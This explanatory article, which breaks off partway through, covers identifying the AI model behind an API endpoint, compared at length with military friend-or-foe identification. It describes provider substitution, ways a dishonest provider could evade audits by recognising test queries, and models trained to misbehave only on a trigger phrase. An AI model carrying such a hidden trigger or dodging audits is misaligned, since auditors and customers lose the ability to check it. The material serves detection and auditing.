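# Identifying the AI model behind an API when the provider does not cooperate

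## Two ways to identify a target, and why AI endpoints raise the same problem

Most companies that use an AI language model do not hold a copy of it. Their software uses an application programming interface (API) to send text over the internet to an endpoint, an address at which a provider serves a model, and receives text in reply. The provider may also be the model's developer, the organisation that trained it, but many developers publish their models for others to run. A call may also go through a gateway, a reseller that passes calls on to several providers, often choosing among them by price or spare capacity. The caller receives text, a bill and a model name.

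The provider's software writes that name into the response. Nothing in an ordinary response ties the name to the computation that produced the text, so outsiders can't check it directly. A provider might serve a small model under a large one's name to save money, which is called substitution. A gateway might misroute a call, or a developer might replace a model and keep the old name. To identify the model, an auditor (such as a customer, regulator or researcher) has to work from what the endpoint returns.

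Military engineers have worked on a similar problem since the invention of radar, which detects an object but does not show whose it is. They developed two kinds of solution. Cooperative identification uses a signal that the target sends deliberately, while non-cooperative recognition uses features that the target reveals unintentionally. Both have counterparts for AI endpoints, but the analogy is imperfect, and understanding where it fails requires some knowledge of what runs behind an endpoint.

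### What runs behind an endpoint

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed until the developer trains the model further. When an API call arrives, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to compute a score for every token that could come next. It converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this random choice, called sampling, the same weights can produce different answers to the same question.

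A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the drawing is. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the highest-scoring token has a probability of about 67 percent. At 0.5 its probability rises to 87 percent, and at 2 it falls to 51 percent. An auditor who compares two endpoints at different temperatures will therefore find different word frequencies even if the weights are identical.

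The system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the caller's message. The caller can write one, and the provider can add another that the caller never sees. An instruction to answer briefly, or to act as a bank's assistant, changes the length and tone of the model's answers and can change the name it gives when asked what it is.

Quantization means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, so the provider needs far fewer chips to serve it. But the weights have to be rounded, because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. Rounding changes the scores, usually too little for a reader to notice in any one answer, though the effect may show up across many.

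Many current models also have a reasoning setting, which controls how much intermediate reasoning the model writes before its visible answer. More reasoning means a longer wait and more billed tokens. Providers often hide this reasoning or show only a summary.

The configuration consists of the system prompt, precision, reasoning setting and sampling settings. An auditor can only test the weights in some configuration, and can't see all of that configuration.

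### Targets that announce themselves

Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. That share prompted the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), then a research office of the US Congress, to study how forces tell friend from foe. Its general chapter, *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), sets out the principles, and *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993) describes the equipment.

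The early devices were crude. In 1937 British engineers ran an antenna wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and switched it on and off with a cam, so that the radar echo grew stronger and weaker in a known pattern. This worked for one aircraft, but a group would have produced a jumble of echoes. Two years later the US Navy put a set of rotating rods on a destroyer for a similar effect, but any enemy could have copied them. Engineers moved on to the transponder, a radio that sends its own reply when it receives a query.

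In the Mark XII, the standard US system when OTA was writing, an operator who sees an unknown aircraft on the radar sends a query of two pulses at 1.03 gigahertz in the same direction as the radar beam. The gap between the pulses specifies the question, with 3 microseconds for Mode 1, 5 for Mode 2 and 8 for Mode 3. The aircraft's transponder replies at 1.09 gigahertz with two framing pulses and, between them, twelve time slots that each hold a pulse or stay empty. This allows 4,096 different replies, enough to give the number of a particular aircraft. Civil air traffic control uses the same scheme.

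In those modes, anyone with the right radio can send a query or answer one. Mode 4 adds encryption. Its query starts with four pulses that synchronise the clocks, followed by up to 32 that carry encrypted proof that the query comes from a friend. The transponder doesn't respond to invalid queries, and it answers valid ones with three pulses after one of sixteen possible delays.

OTA lists three ways to defeat such a system:

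- **Exploitation** is getting information out of it. An enemy who records a valid query and rebroadcasts it can make friendly aircraft reply, and so give away both their identity and their position.
- **Spoofing** is appearing friendly, by recording or guessing a valid reply.
- **Denial** is preventing its use. Jamming is the obvious method, and military users considered the Mark XII easy to jam.

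Denial can also come from the system's own users. Several experienced pilots told OTA that over Vietnam they switched their transponders off as soon as they entered enemy airspace. They feared that a query, from the enemy or even from their own side, would trigger a reply that revealed them. OTA thought this indirect form of denial was perhaps the most important. Better encryption would not solve it, because the pilots also feared genuine queries.

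Later equipment closes some of these gaps. According to the trade newspaper Defense Daily, Mode 4 codes changed once a day, while those of its successor, Mode 5, change every few seconds. This leaves an enemy little time to reuse a recording. Mode 5 also sends a final query just before a weapon is released, seeking a reply even from a transponder in standby, according to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). NATO set a deadline for the changeover, but Armada International's *À La Mode* expected Mode 4 to remain in use for some time afterwards.

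No such improvement lets a transponder identify an enemy. *Avoiding Fratricide* defines positive identification as identification from the presence of some evidence, so a valid reply can positively identify a friend, but silence cannot positively identify anything. A silent target may be an enemy, a neutral, or a friend whose set is broken or switched off. The US General Accounting Office's *Combat Identification Systems* (1995) makes the same point and adds that the friend's equipment has to be compatible as well as working. How forces treat a silent target therefore depends on the rules of engagement. Defenders of an aircraft carrier treat an unknown aircraft as hostile until it proves otherwise, because a single attacker could cripple the ship. Fighters covering a wide area, with more defences behind them, start by assuming that an unknown aircraft may be friendly.

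Continuous position exchange identifies friendly forces before anyone takes aim. Under Blue Force Tracking, a U.S. Army system, vehicles work out their positions by satellite navigation and report them over a network, so commanders can see where their own side is, even beyond the line of sight. The U.S. Army's *Joint Battle Command-Platform* (2015) describes the system's successor and sums up its use in three questions: where the user is, where friends are and where the enemy is. The Army has put Blue Force Tracking on more than 130,000 platforms, according to its *Soldiers 'fight on arrival' with new blue force tracking system*.

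Coverage was much thinner at first. Bialos and Koehl (2005), in *The NATO Response Force*, a study for the US National Defense University, put the number of sets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq at about 1,200, generally in one or two vehicles per company. Friendly fire still occurred. Even with more sets, position reports could not confirm that a particular target is friendly. A tank's computer could calculate the position of whatever is in the gunsight and compare it with the reported positions of friendly vehicles, but OTA's chapter on land targets points out that a match shows only that some friendly vehicle is near that spot. With an error of dozens of metres, the friendly vehicle might be behind a clump of trees, and the target in the gunsight might be something else.

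### Recognition by signature

The alternative is to measure the target itself. Intelligence agencies call this kind of work measurement and signature intelligence (MASINT). The measurement is a quantity that an instrument records, such as a frequency or a temperature, and the signature is the distinctive pattern that lets an analyst later recognise the same kind of object. The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the US Defense Department, said the basic advantage of non-cooperative methods is that nobody has to modify the target. These methods can therefore provide positive evidence that a target is an enemy, which a transponder never does.

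One such method, jet engine modulation, uses radar waves that enter an aircraft's air intake, strike the spinning blades of the fan or compressor and bounce back with slightly altered frequencies. The pattern of shifts is characteristic of a particular type of engine. But *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* stresses that the method identifies the engine, not the aircraft. The Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same engine type, so the method cannot tell them apart. It can also give different results for aircraft of the same type, since some US F-16 fighters had General Electric engines and others had Pratt & Whitney ones. The method also works only when the geometry between radar and target is right.

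High-resolution radar identifies an aircraft by its airframe. A radar pulse lasting a microsecond is about 300 metres long, far longer than an aircraft, so the aircraft appears as a blob. A pulse of a few nanoseconds is short enough for echoes from separate surfaces to arrive separately. These echoes form a range profile, a row of peaks along the line of sight, which a computer compares with a catalogue of known profiles. The catalogue is hard to build because an aircraft's side profile looks nothing like its head-on profile. Somebody has to record or calculate profiles for every potentially hostile type from every angle and, *Avoiding Fratricide* adds, in each of its configurations and weapon loads. The matching method also has to stay secret, because an enemy who knew which features mattered could suppress or alter them.

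OTA was describing radars still in development, but recent work shows that identification still depends on angle. In *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026) trained neural networks to identify individual ships from range profiles. Given a single profile and no angle, their best network named the right ship 64 percent of the time in a set of 100 ships and 74 percent in a set of 93. Supplying the angle raised these figures to 74 and 79 percent. Using sequences of profiles improved accuracy further. On the set of 93, one network reached about 91 percent with the angle and 80 percent without it. The angle helped far more on the set of 100, but the researchers suspect that the network was using the angle itself to recognize ships, since some may have appeared mostly at angles where few others did.

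Two features of that experiment will matter for AI. Every test profile came from a ship that the network had already been trained on, so the figures do not measure how well it handles unfamiliar ships. The researchers also worked out the true angles using headings from AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity and position, so a catalogue meant to recognise ships without their cooperation was built partly from data the ships had broadcast themselves.

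Recognition from signatures is probabilistic. According to OTA, exercises on test ranges indicated that a few percent of the targets identified as hostile were friendly. That error rate might be tolerable in a war for survival between equals, but when most of the aircraft in the sky are friendly, it could kill as many friends as the enemy does. OTA's remedy was to combine signature recognition with transponder queries. If a signature method wrongly calls a friend hostile 10 percent of the time, and a transponder query misses 10 percent of friends, only 1 percent of friends fail both tests. This holds only if the two errors are independent, and OTA warns in a footnote that they may not be, because battle damage could change an aircraft's signature and knock out its transponder at the same time.

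### A beacon filed under the wrong heading

It is easy to put a device in the wrong family. An online encyclopedia's article on MASINT cites Bialos and Koehl on the disappointments of non-cooperative target recognition. It describes infrared beacons as disappointing for this function and millimetre-wave recognition (using radio waves a few millimetres long) as more promising. The passage ends by warning that MASINT cannot identify who is inside a tank or aircraft.

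Bialos and Koehl's account, in an appendix, is different. They name three approaches to avoiding friendly fire: transponders, radio triangulation and non-cooperative recognition. They say that non-cooperative recognition had some success aboard fighters and airborne radar planes, but that no one had ever used it to track ground forces. Data from unlike sensors was hard to combine quickly enough, and after the Cold War allies and enemies often drove the same vehicles. Their discussion of non-cooperative recognition ends there, and the next paragraph covers the infrared beacons that the US Army bought for its own vehicles after the Gulf War. The beacons were useful only at night and in good visibility. The Army then sought an all-weather replacement and chose the Battlefield Combat Identification System, a millimetre-wave transponder that replies when another vehicle or aircraft queries it.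 The encyclopedia writer seems to have read these neighbouring paragraphs as one argument.

The other sources agree on the classification. OTA's chapter on land targets treats beacons as a way for a friendly vehicle to identify itself, lists the millimetre-wave system under question-and-answer systems, and covers non-cooperative identification under a separate heading. GAO also calls the millimetre-wave system cooperative. The passage therefore needs correcting, because both devices were cooperative and the beacons' shortcomings are not evidence about signature recognition. OTA criticised the blinking near-infrared lights as signals, because an enemy with a thousand-dollar night-vision device could see them, yet they did not show up in the far-infrared gunsights on US armoured vehicles.

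Identification is cooperative when the target means to identify itself, regardless of the kind of sensor used or whether the target emits anything. Cooperative and non-cooperative identification are easy to confuse because an infrared sensor detects a beacon just as it detects a hot engine. *Avoiding Fratricide* counts painted insignia as cooperative, although paint only reflects light, and notes that an enemy tricked into transmitting has not cooperated.

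The remark about who is inside holds up better, although Bialos and Koehl do not discuss crews in their treatment of friendly fire. In the Gulf War, Syrian allies and Iraqi enemies had the same Soviet tanks, so a gunner could not tell from the shape of the hull which army was driving. A good signature can still single out one machine, though identifying its owner or crew is a separate matter. The Defense Science Board described using peculiarities in a radar transmitter's spectrum to link it to the tail number of one aircraft, and Brient and colleagues were separating individual ships, many of them alike in length and width.

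### From aircraft to endpoints

The model name in an API response is a weak cooperative signal. It resembles the Mark XII without Mode 4, because any provider can send any name without a secret key. Radar operators usually worry about aircraft that don't reply, whereas nearly every endpoint gives a name, and a dishonest provider gives the same name as an honest one. The closest equivalent to an encrypted reply is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software and weights it has loaded, but the provider has to offer it. Providers can also switch off other signals by withholding the probabilities behind each token or hiding the model's reasoning. They may have commercial reasons for this that are unrelated to model substitution.

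That leaves the signature, usually called a fingerprint in AI, which is a measurable pattern in a model's choice of words, the timing of its output or the number of tokens it uses. Configuration affects a fingerprint much as viewing angle affects a radar signature, since the same weights give different readings under different system prompts or at different precision. A radar operator can estimate a ship's angle from its track, but an auditor, who can often set the temperature, has no comparable way to observe a hidden system prompt. As with the jet engine, a fingerprint may pick out what several products have in common and miss the difference the auditor cares about, because the products may run on the same weights or on weights that share an ancestor.

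An auditor also needs a catalogue. For AI, this is a reference model, meaning a trusted copy or endpoint of the claimed model. If the developer has published the weights, the auditor can run a copy. Otherwise, the auditor usually uses the developer's own endpoint and relies on the developer to say which model it serves. In that case, as with the ships, the non-cooperative method depends on cooperative identification for its reference.

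The comparison fails in two respects. First, an auditor can send thousands of queries, choose their wording and repeat them next week, while a tank crew has seconds and a radar operator takes whatever angle the target presents. Weak evidence can therefore accumulate for the auditor, as it seldom can in combat. Second, the provider receives every query as readable text, whereas a radar pulse reaches an aircraft without the pilot handling it first. A provider that recognises a test can send it to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

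## Deciding what is to be identified

Before choosing a method, an auditor has to decide which fact about the endpoint to establish. The question "Which model is this?" can mean at least five things, and a test that answers one may be useless for another.

| Question | What counts as an answer | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Which family? | A developer's line of models, or a common ancestor | A buyer whose rules exclude certain developers |
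| Which exact version? | One particular set of weights | A customer checking a bill |
| Which configuration? | The weights plus the system prompt and other settings | A regulator relying on earlier safety tests |
| Does it derive from another model? | Evidence that its training built on the other model | A developer enforcing a licence |
| Who runs it, and with what instructions? | A named organisation and the text of its system prompt | Someone investigating an incident |

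"Family" is a loose term. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses it for models that share an ancestor. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) lists Hermes 3 as its own family, although the model's full name includes "Llama 3.1", and puts Google's open Gemma models in the Gemini family. An auditor who reports "Llama family" should therefore say whether the term means models made by Meta or models built on a Meta model.

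For billing, the exact version matters, but names and weights don't always match one to one. Bruckner notes that gateways often list the same weights under several names, for example as a dated snapshot and as a free tier. They also offer aliases that always point to the latest release. If the contract names an alias, the provider can change the weights without breaching the contract.

Safety evaluation requires identifying the configuration as well as the model, because a model that gives safe answers under one system prompt may give dangerous ones under another. A change in configuration can also look like a change of model. For example, Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off answers much like its predecessor, Kimi K2.

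A licence check has nearly the opposite requirement. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires anyone who builds a product on the model to say so. To enforce such a term, a developer must recognise the model even after someone has fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular purpose) and given it a new system prompt. *Stemma* (2026), a method for testing derivation, counts two endpoints as related if their models are identical or linked by derivation, whatever their configurations, although a safety auditor could correctly call the same two endpoints different.

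A fingerprint tells an incident investigator only what the endpoint serves now. To learn what it served last month, and on whose instructions, the investigator needs earlier measurements or the operator's records.

### Type and occupant

The encyclopedia passage on military signatures ended with a warning that they cannot identify who is inside a tank. For an AI model, the weights would correspond to the type of vehicle. An auditor could recognise the weights, much as jet engine modulation can be used to recognise an engine, without learning who or what was directing them.

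But "occupant" here covers both the people responsible for the endpoint and the system prompt, along with any hidden behaviour that steers the model. A system prompt can change the model's fingerprint, whereas a tank's crew does not change the shape of the hull.

*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan et al., 2026) measures how well an auditor can detect such changes. It defines an instance as a set of weights plus its system prompt and sampling settings, so the same model under a different prompt, or at lower precision, counts as a different instance. Its library holds 237 instances of 25 open models. Each model appears at four temperatures without a system prompt, and at one temperature with each of four system prompts. Four models also appear in two quantized forms, each under four settings, and five appear in a version whose weights were edited to stop the model refusing requests.

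The method works because language models are bad at producing random sequences. The auditor asks for 500 symbols chosen at random from a pair of words such as "car" and "sun", then converts the reply into zeros and ones. To be truly random, the model would have to give both words about the same probability at every step, but for most word pairs the probabilities were within a factor of two of each other less than a quarter of the time. The pattern of repeats and alternations depends on the weights, the prompt and the temperature together. Software reduces each reply to 57 statistics, including 31 from a standard suite for testing random number generators. A classifier trained on about 300 replies per instance then identifies the model, and another identifies which of that model's instances produced the replies.

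When every target is already in the library, FLIPS identifies the right instance 77 percent of the time from 32 replies. LLMmap, an earlier fingerprinting tool, reached at most 33 percent after retraining on the same instances. FLIPS almost never mistakes one model for another, but it gets the system prompt wrong in 17 percent of samples, against 67 percent for a random guess. Its accuracy also depends on what the prompt says. It recognised instances 86 percent of the time when the prompt told the model to be an "evil trusted confidant", but only 57 percent of the time when the prompt described the user as conservative and 55 percent when it described the user as liberal.

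These results replace much higher ones that came from a data error. The original abstract of *FLIPS* gave 96 percent for known instances and 90 percent when some were unknown, and Parikh quotes both figures. Some of the randomness tests return no value for certain sequences, and the code filled each gap with the average for that same instance, calculated before the researchers separated training data from test data. The filler value therefore revealed which instance had produced the sequence. Without the error, the original method scores 24.6 percent with eight replies, down from 96.2 percent. Richardeau and colleagues then improved the method to reach the current figures.

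FLIPS still has a serious weakness with instances missing from its library. When the researchers held out a tenth of the instances, FLIPS flagged 41 percent of the samples from them as unfamiliar, but only 23 percent of its flags were correct. In a batch of 1,000 samples with 96 from unfamiliar instances, that would mean about 39 correct flags and 133 false ones. Unfamiliar instances are hard to detect because most closely resemble one in the library. In 91 percent of cases, the closest match differed from the true instance in a single attribute, such as the system prompt. The library contains only four system prompts, although companies can write any they like. So FLIPS can often recognise known instructions by their effects, but it can't reveal the text of unknown ones.

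Behaviour hidden in the weights is harder to judge. FLIPS recognised the models with their refusals removed 75 percent of the time, while LLMmap generally identified them as the originals, as expected of a tool designed to identify a model despite modifications. A developer could also train a model to misbehave only when a particular phrase appears. If the model answers everything else as before, requests for random words will not reveal the change.

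The military warning applies much better to people. If two companies run the same weights in the same configuration, their answers come from the same distribution, apart from small numerical differences between servers, so an auditor can't tell the companies apart by sending more queries. The auditor needs contracts, account records or the provider name that a gateway reports, which itself depends on cooperation. Richardeau and colleagues compare FLIPS to a licence plate, which criminals can forge but which covers most ordinary cases. The comparison is fair with respect to forgery, since they assume an honest provider. But a plate can be traced to a registered keeper because somebody maintains a register of keepers, whereas a FLIPS match identifies only a configuration that the regulator has already tested.

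### Two models that answer alike

Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, markets a model called Palmyra X5 as its own. In two studies, Palmyra X5 answered almost exactly like Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba.

Bruckner asked 165 models on the gateway OpenRouter for a random number, a favourite colour, a city and similar answers, in four languages, and recorded how often each model gave each answer. He compared models on a scale from 0, for identical answer frequencies, to 1, for no answers in common. Different models were typically 0.463 apart. Chance alone typically put two halves of a single model's answers 0.140 apart. Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B were 0.141 apart, which is less than the typical distance of 0.227 between two providers serving the same model.

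Parikh used 96 other questions, such as "Name a smell", and a panel of 94 models. Palmyra X5's nearest neighbour was again Qwen3 235B, and Qwen3 235B's nearest neighbour was Palmyra X5. On average, Palmyra X5's answers to a question were about ten times as probable under Qwen3 235B's profile as under the next-nearest model's.

Parikh says this shows only that the two models answer alike. Nearest-neighbour results would look the same whichever model came first. He adds that OpenRouter bills 243 input tokens for a one-line question to Palmyra X5, against 12 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so hidden instructions may be affecting Palmyra's answers. But it is hard to see why such instructions would make them resemble those of one particular Qwen release.

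Writer (2025) announced Palmyra X5 on 28 April 2025, but the Qwen release in both studies is labelled 2507, for July 2025. The original Palmyra X5 therefore cannot have been built from that release, although Writer could have changed the weights behind the name later, or both models could descend from an earlier Qwen model. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, which records the company's answers to a questionnaire, Writer says that Palmyra X5 was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens of text and uses 50 billion weights for each token. The Qwen model uses only 22 billion per token, according to its full name. If Writer's figures still described the model when Bruckner and Parikh tested it, the endpoint was not simply serving Qwen's weights under another name.

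Some connection with Qwen seems likely, because the match is so close and appears with two different sets of questions, but the kind of connection is unknown. Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5, though it has for the successor. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) says that Palmyra x6 was built on the open model GLM-5.2. This neither confirms nor refutes the suspicion about X5, but it shows how a derived model can keep its parent's behaviour. During fine-tuning, the team kept a frozen copy of GLM-5.2 and penalised the new model for moving away from the copy's probabilities, so that it would not lose abilities it already had.

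### Proving derivation

Similar behavior can be a misleading guide to whether one model was derived from another. In Bruckner's data, Cogito v2.1, which its developer built on DeepSeek V3, is most similar to DeepSeek models. But a Nemotron model that Nvidia derived from Llama 3.3 is closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, apparently because later training overwrote the behavior it inherited. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

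Similarity may identify a model's relatives correctly but not its parent. *TokenPrint* (2026) ranks possible parents using measurements from inside the models, which requires more access than an API gives. For five models that DeepSeek had built on Qwen or Llama, the documented parent ranked first once and second four times. In those four cases, a close relative ranked first, such as a sibling or a newer model from the same developer. These rankings are good evidence of a model's family, but a licence dispute may depend on which release the company used.

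A more careful approach is to look for excess similarity. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models (2025)* tests whether a suspect's outputs match those of the supposed parent more often than they match those of unrelated models. It uses no fixed threshold, because heavy fine-tuning lowers the match rate by an unpredictable amount. But the result depends on the comparison models, and if the true parent is not among them, its sibling may look like the parent. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) also warn in *SeedPrints* that researchers have mostly evaluated lineage tests after fine-tuning, where detection is much easier, so the reported success rates may create false confidence.

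Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of lookalikes by using the order of the training data. Language models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle the data, so the order is random, and a model with no connection to that training run has no reason to favour its later examples. The developer takes n examples from the run and measures how probable the suspect model finds each one. It then computes the rank correlation ρ between those probabilities and the examples' positions in the training order. To find out how often chance alone would produce such a correlation, it calculates

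t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

and looks the result up in a standard statistical distribution. The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With ρ at 0.01, ten thousand examples give a t of about 1, which chance would exceed about one time in six. A million examples give a t of about 10, which chance would exceed less than once in 10²³ trials.

The researchers tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with public training data. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. Three of the weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that a copier may have to sacrifice some quality to escape the test. The test also worked when the suspect model returned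 only text. It also revealed a mistake in one of the reference models, a widely used version of Pythia. According to its documentation, the model was trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed, but the test results overwhelmingly indicated that it was trained on the version that still had them.

An outsider can't run this test on Palmyra X5 without help from Qwen's developer, because it requires the order of Qwen's training data. Palmyra's provider would not have to cooperate. Developers may be reluctant to release training data for legal or commercial reasons, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of just one part, such as the Wikipedia articles, to let others check a claim.

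## Checking what the endpoint says about itself

The easiest check is to read the information an endpoint returns about itself. Each response carries a model name and often other metadata, and the model will usually answer if the auditor asks who made it. Some developers also plant marks in their models' weights or output text so that they can recognise them later. All of these signals depend on cooperation from the provider or the developer, but some are much harder to fake than others, depending on who controls the signal and what a dishonest provider would need to reproduce it.

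| Signal | Who controls it | What a dishonest provider needs to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name in the response | Whoever runs the server or gateway | A text setting |
| Backend string in the metadata | Whoever runs the server or gateway | A text setting |
| The model's answer about its identity | The developer, through training, and anyone who can write a system prompt | One line of system prompt |
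| Secret prompt-and-response pair | The developer, through training | Knowledge of the pair |
| Statistical watermark | Whoever runs the sampling software with the key | The key, or enough watermarked text to imitate |

### The name and the metadata

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, lets the operator choose the name that callers see. According to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, the operator can list one or more names, and the server puts the first into the model field of every response. If the operator lists none, the field shows the name or file path of the model that the operator told the server to load. A dishonest operator only has to add one option to the command that starts the server.

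Gateways also change model names, often for good reasons. Envoy AI Gateway's *model name virtualization* gives the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has quite different identifiers on Google's cloud and Amazon's. The gateway translates a single name into each provider's identifier, so an application can use both. The model field in responses also varies. In gproxy's *Models & Aliases*, the gateway overwrites this field in ordinary responses with the alias the caller sent. Envoy AI Gateway also lists services that return a dated version name and others that return no model field. A returned name that is more specific than the requested one at least shows that the field is not a plain echo.

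The same function can hide a substitution. According to Claude Code Hub's *Model redirect*, the client "remains completely unaware" of the change. All API Hub's *Model Redirect* builds such mappings automatically for New API, a program for reselling model access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and found that 11 ran on New API or its parent, One API. Using this software is not evidence of cheating, because a redirect may lead to the same model under another supplier's name. Across the 24 endpoints tested in the paper, price did not predict how far accuracy fell below that of the official service, so it is little help to buyers in judging an endpoint. Some other sellers now display a "model verification passed" badge, but buyers cannot verify that either.

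A wrong name can also be an accident. According to a 2025 bug report, LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, ignored the requested model name whenever only one model was running, so a caller who asked for a different model would have got an answer from that one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, cite the report when they warn that providers may misconfigure a system without realising it.

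Some responses include an optional second label, called system_fingerprint. The provider's software writes this string, so despite its name it isn't a measurement of the model's behaviour. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for openai.types.chat.chat_completion* reproduces OpenAI's Python library, which describes the field as representing the backend configuration and suggests using it to notice changes that might make outputs less repeatable. As the consultant Vincent Schmalbach points out, a new value shows that the provider has reported a different configuration, but not what changed. An unchanged value is even less informative, because a provider could replace the model and keep the string.

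Other software uses the field differently. *server : add system_fingerprint to chat/completion (#10917)*, a change to the open-source server llama.cpp, fills it with the server's own build number. That identifies the serving program, which can run many different models. The same server also has an address that requires no password and returns the path of the loaded model file. In the documentation's example, the path includes the model's name, its size of 8 billion weights and its 4-bit format. An operator who leaves that address open may reveal more than intended, although renaming the file would be enough to mislead an auditor.

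### Asking the model who made it

When someone asks a model for its name, it generates a likely answer, as it does for any other question, because its weights carry no label that it can look up. The answer depends on its training text, any examples of its own name that the developer used in fine-tuning, and the system prompt.

*who do llms self identify as*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, almost any model trained to be an assistant would name OpenAI as its maker, because ChatGPT was the example of an AI assistant in the training text. A commenter on an earlier post, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, says that some models whose training text predates 2022 and whose fine-tuning included no name call themselves Siri or Alexa.

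Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, can pass on the other model's name as well as its skills. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, of using about 24,000 accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. But a wrong name does not prove distillation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has called itself both ChatGPT and DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, and text by many chatbots now appears in the data that developers collect.

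A system prompt that assigns a persona can override all of this. Hidden prompts are common enough that the earlier LessWrong survey had to leave out 25 models because every available provider of those models inserted one.

The later survey covered 190 models, using providers that did not appear to add hidden text. Each model was given no system prompt and was asked eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", five times in each of eight languages. About 60 percent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1 percent of its 320 answers. A minority of models made most of the errors and raised the overall rate to about 8 percent.

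The share of models that ever give a wrong name depends heavily on how many times each model is asked. A model that errs in 0.5 percent of its answers has about a 24 percent chance of at least one error in 56 answers and an 80 percent chance in 320. This may explain part of the difference between the two surveys, since the earlier one made 56 calls per model and found wrong names in 38 of 102 models. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. An auditor should therefore look for the error rate of the particular model, not the share of models that ever err.

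Those rates vary widely. In the earlier survey, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave another model's name in 77 percent of its responses and Kimi K2.5 in 39 percent, including names that appeared only in their reasoning. The rates also vary by language. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while Qwen2.5 models often did so in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese.

Krishna and Jain (2026) asked about identity less directly, by hiding the question inside a story, an unrelated task or a picture. If the model evaded it, another model generated up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. Their test is also called *Stemma* but is separate from the derivation method of that name. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which the model plainly gave a false identity ranged from 0 to 82 percent. That share fell between releases, from 61 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 11 percent for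 K2.6, and from 74 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect, but did not test, that the developers strengthened identity training.

Even correct answers tend to be vague. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes 320 trials with four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models named the right family in 314 trials but never gave their exact model name. Parikh found the same problem with one of Mistral's own endpoints. Its answers resembled those of a newer Mistral release than the one advertised, but it gave Mistral AI as its maker, which would be true of either release. Zhu and colleagues rate identity questions as cheap but inaccurate, because the answers do not reveal a model's size, version or precision.

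### When a self-report is worth having

A provider that sells a small model as a large one can make it give the advertised name with one line of system prompt, so an answer that matches the advertisement is almost worthless as evidence. A cheaper model's name is stronger evidence, because a careful cheat would have suppressed it. For example, an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick returned the name Gemma 4, which was a good reason to investigate further.

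How strong a reason this is depends on what the genuine model would have answered. Two other providers' Maverick endpoints named Llama and Meta every time Parikh asked. But when Kimi K2.5 gave a wrong name in the later LessWrong survey, it was nearly always Claude, so an endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 that answers "Claude" may well be genuine. The auditor should ask a reference model the same question in the same language and compare how often each name comes up. The question should be open-ended, because many models will answer yes to "Are you Qwen?"

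Even then, a difference can be hard to interpret. The later survey found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's cloud than through Anthropic's own API. The survey had screened both for hidden prompts but did not establish the cause.

A model's visible reasoning sometimes contradicts its answer. One endpoint in Parikh's audit, sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash, named DeepSeek in its replies, but its reasoning included the line "You are a large language model, trained by Google" and a passage about whether it could call itself Gemma. Parikh treats this as weak evidence that a system prompt was hiding a substitution, because models often invent instructions when someone asks about them, and he leaves the case unresolved.

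### Secret prompts and responses

A developer that publishes a model's weights may want to recognise copies later. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) sums up the usual method as fine-tuning on pairs of keys and responses. The best-known version, instructional fingerprinting, works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a trigger prompt that ordinary users are unlikely to type and an unrelated response.
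2. It fine-tunes the model until the trigger produces that response, while trying to leave other behaviour unchanged.
3. It releases the weights and keeps the pair secret.
4. Later, it sends the trigger to a suspect endpoint and checks whether the output begins with the planted response.

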